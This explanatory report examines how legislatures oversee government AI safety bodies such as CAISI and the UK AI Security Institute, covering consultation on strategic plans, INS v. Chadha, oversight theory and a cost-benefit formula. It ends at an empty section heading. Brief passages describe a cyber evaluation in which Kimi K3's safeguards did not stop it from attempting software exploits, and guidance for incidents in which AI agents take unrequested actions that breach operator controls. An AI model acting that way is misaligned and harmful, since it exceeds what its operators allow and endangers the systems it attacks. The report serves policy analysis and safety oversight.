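# Legislative oversight of government AI safety bodies: consultation before plans are adopted, and reports afterwards

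## What government AI safety bodies are, and how they answer to legislatures

Since 2023 governments have set up offices to study the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the harm they might do, such as helping people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. An AI safety body is a government unit that tests, sets standards for or regulates advanced AI, whatever its official name. The definition doesn't depend on names because they change, and the American body is already on its third. These bodies deal with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws that apply specifically to frontier developers usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, and often by their revenue or spending as well.

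A legislature can try to influence an AI safety body before it makes decisions, or find out later what it did. A key document is the strategic plan, in which a public body sets its goals, priorities and methods for a coming period. A duty of prior consultation requires the body to show the legislature a draft of the plan and consider any comments the legislature makes before adopting it, but the body may reject them all. Reporting afterwards is a duty to tell the legislature what the body has already decided or done. In Westminster-style parliaments, this often takes the form of laying, in which a minister formally presents a document to parliament. Laying puts the document on the record but does not by itself give members power to change it.

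*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Others must be able to observe what an agent does, a competent forum must be able to make the agent justify it, and that forum must be able to impose consequences. A report meets only the first condition. A hearing can meet the second, and the third requires something like control of the budget. All three conditions concern past conduct, whereas prior consultation allows debate while the plan can still change.

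### What the bodies do

Testing is central to the work of both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates what a test involves. The testers had the model attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also asked it to turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code,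 while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI also writes standards, which is slower work. In October 2026 CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach their operator's controls. One practice is to notify the government. CAISI puts some drafts out for public comment. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Members of Congress may comment on the technical guide like anybody else, but CAISI's own priorities are not open for comment.

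Neither CAISI nor the AI Security Institute has the legal power to grant licences or issue orders. The US Food and Drug Administration has both powers over medical devices. According to Rost, AI-based devices need marketing authorisation, which more than 1,250 had received by early 2025, and the agency can issue recalls, require new labelling or withdraw an authorisation. In AI, other parts of government have so far held the power to give orders. The US Commerce Department, for example, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

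### Bodies with a statute and bodies without one

A government needs no new law to test a company's models with the company's consent or to publish non-binding advice, which is largely why it could create AI safety bodies without asking the legislature. It does need legal authority to issue binding orders.

A legislature creates a statutory body by passing an Act. The Act sets out the body's functions, and it can also set how the head takes and leaves office, what the body must publish and whether it must consult the legislature on its plans. An Act without duties to consult and report secures little more than the body's existence, but the government still needs the legislature's approval to change what the Act lays down.

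A minister or department sets up a non-statutory body within existing powers and budgets, and in law the body is part of the department. The main advantages are that it can start work quickly and change its focus as the technology develops. But whoever set it up can also rename, redirect or close it. The body has no duty of its own to consult the legislature or report to it. General laws on planning and reporting may bind the parent department, but the department can comply with them while hardly mentioning such a small unit.

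### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Congress did not pass a law to establish it. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models, and the institute tested the models under those agreements.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, said that censorship and regulation had been imposed under the guise of national security and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. By March 2026 NIST (2026)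 listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two were about spreading AI through the American economy and helping American AI abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and two were about secure deployment and protection from adversaries. CAISI had meanwhile renegotiated its earlier testing agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish CAISI in statute, told a House hearing in January 2026 that many of its functions had stayed the same under both administrations. The change of mission matters for oversight because it happened without a vote in Congress.

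In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) also put Burns's tenure at four days in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the director lost the post within days of his hiring. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent head. The Commerce Department also took down a web page in May about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website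 details* found no public explanation.

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says the pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, and that CAISI would continue testing internally. Transformer also reported the halt, and in November ABC News said CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

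That description overstates the pause. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. Both are about Chinese models, which suggests that the pause never applied to such models or soon ended for them. Khanna, citing press reports, complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan of 2025 had told CAISI to study both and to publish "as appropriate", but the executive can set aside a plan it wrote itself.

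In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order applies to official communications and other non-statutory documents, so it presumably could not have changed a name set by an Act of Congress. Most of the letters and bills about the body still use the name CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

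### The AI Security Institute

Britain's institute also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. Like CAISI, it is part of a government department and has no Act of its own. In January 2025 the government promised to put it on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government did not promise a regulator.

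The AI Security Institute took its new name in 2025, but at the start of December 2026 it still has no statute, nearly two years after one was promised. In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister's reply, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), discussed economic opportunity and existing regulators but did not mention the institute. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) described the institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that by that autumn the expected AI bill had still not appeared and had made no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, though Narayan said in October that the government would legislate wherever necessary. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises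 greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who saw in the plans "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Even so, it has done well. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and Narayan told Parliament that its findings had led to changes in models before release. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. Transformer, which also counts a loan to CAISI, puts it at almost six times CAISI's funding. So a body can be effective without a statute if the government of the day wants it to be, but Parliament has no assurance of hearing from it.

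On 30 November 2026, for example, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that the institute believed AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, though it was not certain. The institute's directors had set out the risks in a letter to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. This openness was generous, but it was entirely his choice, and a prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private.

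### The tools that remain

Legislatures can still use their ordinary powers over the executive to oversee a non-statutory body. The most basic is control over spending. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government put a further £120 million for the institute into its October 2026 budget plans, and public spending needs Parliament's consent. In Washington, a bill that would give CAISI a statute was limited to $20 million by a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Legislatures can control a body's size through its budget more easily than its direction, although Congress can attach conditions to the money.

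Hearings and questions let members make the executive explain its actions. At the January 2026 hearing Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that CAISI should have a statute and, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that it would benefit from more resources. Five months later the administration halted CAISI's reports. Another weakness, shown by the British question of July 2025, is that a minister can reply without answering the question.

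Letters are weaker still. On 26 June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about the halt in publication. Ted Budd is a Republican, like the president, but he could only "request" that they let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He had learned of the halt from a Wall Street Journal story published 17 days earlier. Khanna's letter of 13 August also relied on press reports for the removals, the deleted page and the blocked assessments, and asked for the reasons by 1 September. Both men were relying on leaks because CAISI had no duty to tell Congress anything.

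The strongest of the ordinary tools is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In Congress the majority party generally controls its use, and Khanna wrote as the senior Democrat on a committee while his party was in the minority. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. From January 2027 they will therefore chair the committees that can issue subpoenas. British select committees can also send for people and papers, but officials who appear before them speak on behalf of their ministers. In either country, a committee has to know that something has happened before it can demand documents about it.

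## The range of designs, and when consultation beforehand is worth its delay

Budd and Khanna wrote letters because no statute gave Congress anything better. A legislature that passes a statute for an AI safety body can choose among five main ways to involve itself in the body's plans. The table lists them by legal power, weakest first. The last column matters because a busy legislature will often not respond.

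| Design | Who acts, and when | If the legislature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards | The body reports once it has decided or acted | Nothing changes |
| Finished plan laid before the legislature | The body or its minister adopts the plan, then presents it | The plan goes ahead |
| Consultation on a draft | The body sends a draft, legislators comment, and the body considers their comments before adopting the plan | The body adopts its draft when the time for comments runs out |
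| Report-and-wait provision | The executive decides and tells the legislature, which has a set time to pass a law against the decision | The decision takes effect when the time runs out |
| Approval power | The executive proposes a plan and the legislature votes on it | The plan has no effect |

Legislators can't change the text of a plan laid before them, but they can debate it or question the minister before the body has done most of the work. A report afterwards is mainly useful as evidence for a hearing or a budget decision.

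Of the five designs, consultation is the weakest that takes place before the text is final. How well it works depends largely on whether the Act sets a deadline for comments. If the Act requires only that the body consult a committee before adopting a plan, a committee that never replies may hold the plan up for months, and a hostile chair could do this on purpose. If there is a deadline, such as 45 days, the body can treat silence as meaning that the committee has nothing to add. American agencies must already consult Congress on their strategic plans.

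A report-and-wait provision delays an executive decision for a set period, which gives the legislature time to pass a law against it. If a plan instead needs the legislature's approval, opponents can stop it just by keeping it off the agenda.

The legal ranking is a poor guide to influence. Officials can rewrite a paragraph in a draft without embarrassment, but changing a plan their department has announced means admitting a mistake. A committee that sends good comments on a draft may influence the body more than a chamber that has 60 days to stop a finished plan but lacks the votes.

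### What the US Constitution rules out

Members of Congress may want something stronger than consultation and easier than passing a law, such as a right for one committee or one chamber to strike down a plan. Congress wrote 295 vetoes of this general kind into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, adding more than half of the vetoes after 1969. Eleven presidents, from Wilson to Reagan, objected. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

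Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and had overstayed an American student visa. In June 1974 an immigration judge, using the Attorney General's powers, suspended his deportation because he had lived in the United States for more than seven years, was of good character and would have suffered extreme hardship if deported. The law required the Attorney General to report each suspension to Congress, and it let either House cancel one by a simple resolution. On 16 December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House of Representatives voted to cancel the suspensions of Chadha and five other people, out of 340 cases that a committee had reviewed. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and held no debate or recorded vote. The resolution did not go to the Senate or the president.

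Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law only if both Houses pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each House override a veto. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, concluded that the House had in substance made law, because its vote changed the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside Congress, and because without the veto clause only a new statute could have forced the deportation. The House had therefore skipped two required steps, passage by the Senate and presentation to the president. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for the narrower reason that the House had acted like a court in judging six individuals. Justice Byron White, one of two dissenters, defended the veto as a useful political invention. Burger was willing to grant its usefulness but replied that this could not make it constitutional.

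A committee veto is unconstitutional for the same reason as a one-House veto, since a committee is only part of one House. So is a veto by resolution of both Houses if the resolution never goes to the president. These limits seem to apply to a testing laboratory's strategic plan even if the plan, unlike a deportation, changes no private person's rights. Burger counted executive officials among the people whose duties the House had altered, and a binding veto over CAISI's plan would alter its officials' duties. Powell's narrower reasoning would probably not apply to a strategic plan, because the plan doesn't judge any particular person, but no other justice joined his opinion.

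Congress still has considerable power. The Supreme Court named reporting requirements and time limits on an agency's authority as plainly lawful, so Congress could give an AI safety body legal powers that expire after three years unless the executive returns to Congress and has them renewed. The Constitution also lets the Senate act alone on presidential appointments, and Congress could require Senate confirmation for the head of the body. The judgment did not deal with consultation on a draft, but its reasoning is consistent with it. Comments that a body is free to reject do not change anyone's legal duties, and the duty to ask for them comes from a statute that has passed both Houses and gone to the president.

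Report-and-wait provisions also survive. Burger's example was a 1934 statute on federal court procedure. New rules had to go to Congress at the start of a session and could not take effect until the session closed. Congress used the same technique in 1973, when it passed a law to hold back the proposed Rules of Evidence. It enacted a revised version in January 1975.

The Rules of Evidence, however, were not a president's own policy. A president who supports a body's plan can veto a bill against it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each House. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 would be up to 40 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate if everyone voted. Against a determined president, a waiting period mostly provides time for hearings and press coverage.

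White had suggested that when neither House vetoed a suspension, their silence amounted to approval by both. The majority rejected the idea that Congress could enact an executive proposal into law by staying silent. A drafter therefore can't make a veto clause valid by declaring that silence means consent. Report-and-wait provisions don't have this problem, because the executive's power to decide comes from the original statute, not from Congress's later inaction.

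An earlier approval requirement in the same field worked badly. In 1948 Congress required both Houses to vote in favour before the Attorney General could cancel a deportation. A year later the House Judiciary Committee reported that voting on many thousands of cases a year was "not workable" and was getting in the way of legislation. The workload argument is much weaker for a strategic plan, which arrives once every few years. Congress could presumably still require approval today, as long as the approval is passed as a law and goes to the president. Either House could then block a plan by not voting on it, which comes close to the one-House veto that the Court struck down. But this rule would also leave a body without a current plan whenever Congress was too busy or too divided to act.

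The Court struck out only the veto clause. The duty to report suspensions stayed in force, partly because the Act said the rest should stand if one provision was invalid. Anyone drafting an ambitious oversight clause for an American body should include a similar sentence. The ruling has no force in Britain, where an Act of Parliament can let a single House reject a minister's decision.

### Routine inspection and complaints

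Legal powers are of little use to legislators who don't know when to use them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of finding out. In "police patrols", legislators look for trouble by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field visits and holding hearings, according to the summary in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. In a "fire alarm" system, rules let citizens and interest groups watch an agency on the legislature's behalf and complain when something goes wrong.

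Patrols take a lot of effort, much of it spent on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. Alarms let legislators spend their time where somebody has a grievance, and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave. A legislature that does little routine inspection may therefore still be keeping control. On this view, consultation on a draft plan looks wasteful because it is a patrol. Legislators must read the plan whether or not anyone has objected to it, and most plans probably contain nothing that justifies the effort. Reports afterwards can fit either approach, since a committee may read them routinely or only after a complaint.

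But fire-alarm oversight works only if someone outside the agency knows what it is doing and wants to report it. In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) examined how uneven information from outside leads to uneven political control. A frontier developer knows at once when an AI safety body's test is slow or intrusive, and it can afford lobbyists. But the people who might suffer because the body quietly dropped a test don't know that the test existed. Legislators who rely on complaints will therefore hear much more about excessive testing than about inadequate testing.

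Leaks partly correct this. The newspaper story that prompted Budd's letter worked as an alarm, but only because someone with inside knowledge chose to talk. A statute can make it easier to raise an alarm, for example by protecting staff who go to a committee or by requiring the body to publish a list of the tests it has stopped running. Consultation can catch omissions that draw no complaints from industry. If a plan leaves out biological weapons testing for the next three years, industry will not complain, but a committee that reads the draft has a fair chance of noticing.

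The wider disagreement is about whether legislatures can control expert agencies at all. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two views. Some scholars assume that bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that handing over a decision means giving it up. Others see so much oversight that they assume it must be enough. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* supports the second group, finding that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. Feinstein also thinks Congress is badly designed to provide them. One reason may be that every member benefits from good oversight but only a few do the work, so each member has a reason to leave it to others.

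### Control and expertise

Hearings come after the agency has acted. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) distinguishes this kind of oversight, in which politicians monitor, reward and punish, from control through procedures that an agency must follow before it decides. The paper's premise is that elected officials have limited resources for monitoring, so an agency may depart from their wishes without their noticing. A required procedure can reduce the need to monitor. An agency that must publish a draft and hear certain people before it decides can't surprise the legislature with a settled policy. The choice of who gets heard may also tilt decisions towards the groups that the legislature meant to help, which political scientists call stacking the deck.

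The argument for such procedures supports prior consultation, but the evidence on whether they favour the intended groups is less encouraging. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* looked at a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency had to publish its proposal and take comments. It responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. This suggests that an open call for comments favours people who have a lot to lose, who in AI are likely to be the developers. The finding doesn't prove that Congress had no influence, since Congress could have shaped the result in other ways.

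Tighter control also reduces an agency's competence. *Political Control Versus Expertise* (Bawn, 1995) models a group of legislators who write an agency's procedures without knowing what effects a policy will have (technical uncertainty) or what policy the agency will choose (political uncertainty). An independent agency can make better use of its experts but may drift away from what the legislators wanted. Tight procedures limit the drift but produce little new technical knowledge. Depending on how large the two uncertainties are, legislators should maximise competence, maximise control, or choose a mixture.

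Both uncertainties are large for an AI safety body. Nobody is sure which laboratory tests best predict real harm, which is a reason to leave technical decisions to the experts. CAISI's change of mission in 2025 shows how large the political uncertainty can be. Bawn's model does not settle such a case by itself, but it helps explain why consultation is attractive. If legislators must approve a plan, those who misunderstand a testing method can insist on their mistake. Under consultation, the body can reject bad technical advice and still learn that a committee objects to its priorities. Legislators are well placed to advise on those priorities, such as whether cyber attacks should come before election interference, but not on how many attempts a model should get at each test.

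### How much a draft and its comments can convey

All this assumes the two sides tell each other something useful. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed adviser can tell a decision-maker when the two want different things. Suppose an AI safety body knows how serious a risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A committee doesn't know, and must decide how strong a response to fund. The committee wants the response to match the risk, but the body wants it to be stronger by an amount b, the difference in their aims. The body can say anything it likes without penalty, and the committee can't check.

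The committee won't believe a precise number, because it knows the body would add b to any number the committee took at face value. It can believe a vaguer statement, such as "low", "medium" or "high". Suppose the body divides the scale into N intervals and says only which one the risk falls in. The committee then responds with the middle of that interval. When the risk lies on the boundary between two intervals, the body must be indifferent between the two responses, or it would misreport some risks near the boundary. The body's preferred response, which is b above the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between them.

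It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Since the lengths must add up to 1, the shortest interval has a length of

(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N

as *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) also derives. A length has to be more than zero, so N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If the difference in aims is b = 0.05, the left side is 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 with three messages, which meets the condition, and 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 with four, which doesn't. The body can therefore send at most three distinct messages, covering roughly the lowest 13 per cent of the scale, the next 33 per cent and the top 53 per cent. If b = 0.25, even two messages give 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 1, which is not less than 1, so the body conveys nothing. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that two messages require a difference below 1/4, three require one below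 1/12, and four require one below 1/24.

Even three crude messages reduce the committee's average loss by about four-fifths. If the committee measures its mistakes by the square of the gap between risk and response, its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, with no information and about 0.016 with the three messages. A body that always wants a stronger response can be fairly exact when it reports low risk, because such a report goes against its interest. Its "high" message covers more than half the scale, so the committee learns least from the warnings it would most like to understand.

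The model also applies in reverse when legislators comment on a draft plan, because they are then the advisers and the body decides. A committee chair may know that the public will not accept a certain kind of testing, or that neither party supports a priority. If the body suspects that the chair is speaking for a developer with a data centre in the district, it has good reason to ignore the comment, even if the comment is honest. Developers' influence can therefore undermine consultation even when it changes no comments, because the body has less reason to believe any of them.

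Consultation therefore conveys the most information when legislators and the body already want nearly the same thing, and the least when their aims are far apart, which is when legislators have most reason to worry. This is a problem for anyone who hopes consultation will bring a wayward body into line. Even when aims differ only slightly, good communication is possible but not certain. There is always another stable outcome in which one side says nothing meaningful and the other doesn't listen, and a consultation that has become a ritual looks much like this.

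The model is also narrow. It has one adviser and one quantity, and nothing the adviser says can be checked. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, goes through several ways of relaxing this, and some of them are useful for designing a consultation:

- Evidence that legislators can check works differently from mere assertion. A draft that comes with test results tells a committee more than a draft that only calls a risk serious.
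- A second adviser can help. If the advisers' biases are small compared with the range of possible responses, the decision-maker can in theory get the whole truth from them by threatening an extreme response, which both would dislike, whenever they disagree. No real committee would do quite that, but it can ask an outside laboratory the same question.
- An adviser with several things to report can be believable about their order. In Wolitzky's example a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. Praising both achieves nothing, but saying which one is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, and the buyer gains too.
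- A decision-maker who can commit in advance to how it will use advice can achieve more than one who can't. A statute is one way to commit, for instance by letting the body choose freely among programmes up to a fixed budget.

The seller example suggests asking an AI safety body to rank its priorities. A body that always wants more money can't prove that everything is urgent, but it can say whether cyber or biological testing should come first. Wolitzky is unsure how robust this kind of result is, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods might decide what the seller says. Similarly, a body's preference for one programme might decide how it ranks them. The 1982 theorem still holds, because Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof but supplied a correct one.

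### A break-even calculation

Whether consultation is worth the delay depends on a few quantities that a drafter can at least guess at. It pays when

p × q × T × L > d × D.

Here p is the chance that the draft plan contains a serious error, and q is the chance that legislators catch it. T is the number of months the error would otherwise last, and L is the harm it would do each month. Consultation delays the plan by d months, and D is the harm from each month of delay. The left side is the harm that consultation is expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm from the delay.

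The numbers that follow are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a serious error does 1 unit of harm a month (L = 1) and a month of delay does half as much (D = 0.5). Suppose also that 30 per cent of draft plans contain a serious error, legislators catch 40 per cent of those errors, an uncaught error lasts 15 months, and consultation takes two months.

| Case | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Does consultation pay? |
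|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, q = 0.4, T = 15 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The same, but q = 0.15 | 0.675 | 1.0 | No |
| The same as the first, but T = 4 | 0.48 | 1.0 | No |

The second case might describe a committee without technical staff, and the third a body whose mistakes come to light quickly. If we change one number at a time from the first case, consultation is no longer worthwhile when legislators catch fewer than about 22 per cent of serious errors, when an error would last less than about eight months anyway, or when the delay reaches 3.6 months. A legislature directly controls the delay, and it has considerable control over the share of errors it catches, q, through the staff it hires.

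T is how long an error would last if nobody had seen the draft, so it depends partly on the reports that come afterwards. A body that reports once a year might take 12 months to reveal a mistake and three more to correct it, which gives the 15 months in the first case. Quarterly reports could bring T down to four or five months, provided someone reads them. Good reporting therefore makes consultation less valuable, and a legislature that can't count on prompt, candid reports has more reason to insist on seeing the draft. T is also short when new models make a plan obsolete within months.

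### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the body corrects every error legislators catch, but prior consultation doesn't require it to. If the body accepts only half of the valid warnings, the saving in the first case falls from 1.8 to 0.9, and consultation is no longer worth the delay. This is a reason to make the body answer comments in writing, since it can easily reject a warning when it doesn't have to reply.

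Legislators can also do harm by persuading a body to spoil a good plan. Suppose this happens to one in ten of the 70 per cent of plans without a serious error, and the damage is as large and lasts as long as before. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 15 × 1 = 1.05. Subtracting this from 1.8 leaves 0.75, which is less than the loss from the delay. So a fairly small amount of bad advice could reverse the result.

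Bad advice of this sort is one way capture can occur. Capture means that a public body, or those who oversee it, come to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. When a draft circulates in a legislature, developers have several weeks to lobby against it and may learn which tests to prepare for. But the body itself may be captured, especially if it depends on developers for access to their models, as CAISI and the AI Security Institute do. In that case, legislators who read the draft provide a check that the body's own reports would not. The formula doesn't account for capture, and whether capture favours consultation depends on whether developers have influenced the legislators or the body.

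Some disputes about a plan concern political choices rather than errors that a technically skilled committee could catch. CAISI's new mission was one such choice. An elected legislature has a claim to be heard on such a choice before it takes effect, even if the body ends up adopting the same plan. People who oppose the plan may accept it more readily if their representatives had a chance to argue against it. This legitimacy is hard to weigh against months of delay, but it may be the best reason to consult on goals.

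The formula also omits the effect of consultation on officials before they send the draft. If they know that a committee will read the plan, they may write a better one, which lowers p. Consultation would then appear to achieve little under the formula, even though it had prevented errors. The formula also deals poorly with irreversible harm. A monthly cost makes sense for wasted effort, but if a gap in testing lets a dangerous model through, finding the gap in month four instead of month 15 may be no help. A small chance of such harm can justify a longer delay than the formula would support.

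Delay does much less harm if the old plan stays in force while legislators review the new one. The body keeps testing, so each month of delay loses only the new plan's advantage over the old one. If that lowers D from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss from two months of consultation is 0.2, and all three cases in the table pass. This works less well for a body's first plan, or when a new danger has appeared that the old plan doesn't cover. In both situations, the statute can let the body adopt a temporary plan at once and consult on the permanent one while working under the temporary one.

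## Consulting Congress on strategic plans in the United States

American agencies have had to consult Congress on their strategic plans since the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) of 1993, and the first plans were due by the end of September 1997. The duty to consult was not working well, so Congress strengthened it in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010. Congress changed the reporting rules again in 2024. Anyone writing a consultation clause for an AI safety body can learn from these three decades of practice.

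### What the law requires

The duty to consult Congress on strategic plans is in section 306 of title 5 of the United States Code, *Government Organization and Employees*. Under the current text, the head of each agency must publish a strategic plan by the first Monday in February of the year after a presidential term begins, and must notify the president and Congress. The last deadline was 2 February 2026 and the next is 4 February 2030. Each plan must cover at least the four years after the fiscal year in which the agency submits it.

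A plan starts with a mission statement and general goals for the agency's major functions. It must explain how the agency will reach those goals, including the staff, money and technology it needs and its work with other agencies. It must also connect the goals to the government's wider priorities and the agency's own yearly targets, identify outside factors that could disrupt the goals, and describe the evaluations behind them. Larger agencies add an assessment of their own research and statistics. Most importantly for this section, the plan must describe how the goals incorporate the views the agency obtained from Congress.

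The 1993 wording, which the Department of Defense reproduces, required an agency to consult Congress when developing a plan but set no minimum frequency. The 2010 Act required consultation at least once every two years. Agencies must now seek majority and minority views from the committees that write their governing laws, decide their funding and oversee their work. This protects minority members such as Khanna, because an agency can't satisfy the law by talking only to a friendly chair.

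The two-year minimum roughly matches the life of a Congress. After the Act's first ten years, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had suggested in *Results-Oriented Government* that agencies consult at least once in every new Congress. Since a strategic plan lasts about four years, every other consultation will probably take place when no new plan is being prepared.

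The consultation requirement has several gaps. GAO's *Managing For Results* (March 1997) pointed out that the original Act didn't define consultation, say when it should happen or identify the committees. The 2010 Act identified the committees, but only by type. An agency still doesn't have to send anyone a draft, allow a set time for comments or answer each comment in writing, so it could probably comply by holding a meeting. Section 306 also sets no penalty for failing to consult, and the 1993 Act barred outsiders from suing to enforce it.

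Congress was more precise about the priority goals that the White House sets for the whole government. The U.S. Code's *Agency performance reporting* names eight committees that must be consulted on those goals, including the two Appropriations Committees, and allows for others. Naming the committees avoids arguments about which ones should be consulted. This would be especially useful for AI, which many committees consider part of their jurisdiction.

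Section 306 also requires an agency to "solicit and consider" the views of any person or organisation its plan may affect. If the plan came from an AI safety body, that would include frontier developers. The wording is arguably stronger for developers than for Congress, which the agency need only "consult", although the agency must also describe what it did with Congress's views. Developers can't draft the plan themselves, because only federal employees may do so.

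Three yearly duties follow from the strategic plan, and none of them requires an agency to consult Congress separately.

| Document or process | Timing | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Every four years, in February | Consultation during its development, then notice of publication |
| Performance plan | Every year, by the first Monday in February | Notice of publication |
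| Strategic review | At least once a year, inside the agency | A summary in the performance report |
| Performance report | Every year, within 150 days of the end of the fiscal year | A report on the agency's public website |

The performance plan turns the general goals into measurable targets for the current fiscal year and the next one. The U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* requires the plan to cover every "program activity" in the agency's budget. The performance report compares results with those targets, includes figures for the five previous years, and explains why any targets were missed. Secret material goes into a classified appendix.

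A report of this kind can arrive almost 17 months after the decision it covers. The American fiscal year begins on 1 October, so an agency need not report on a decision made in October 2026 until 27 February 2028. This delay is longer than the 15 months that an uncaught error lasted in the first case of the break-even calculation, and it doesn't include the time needed to correct the error.

The *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024* made the yearly strategic review a legal duty. Each agency's head must assess progress towards each goal, judge how likely the agency is to reach it, and find ways to improve performance on the goals at greatest risk of being missed. But Congress repealed rules that required action plans when an agency missed its goals for one, two or three years in a row.

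The 2024 Act also corrected a drafting mistake. Since January 2011, the law had required agencies to publish their performance updates "no less than 150 days after" the end of the fiscal year. Read literally, this set a minimum wait instead of a deadline. Almost 14 years later, Congress changed "no less than" to "not later than".

### What GAO found about the consultations

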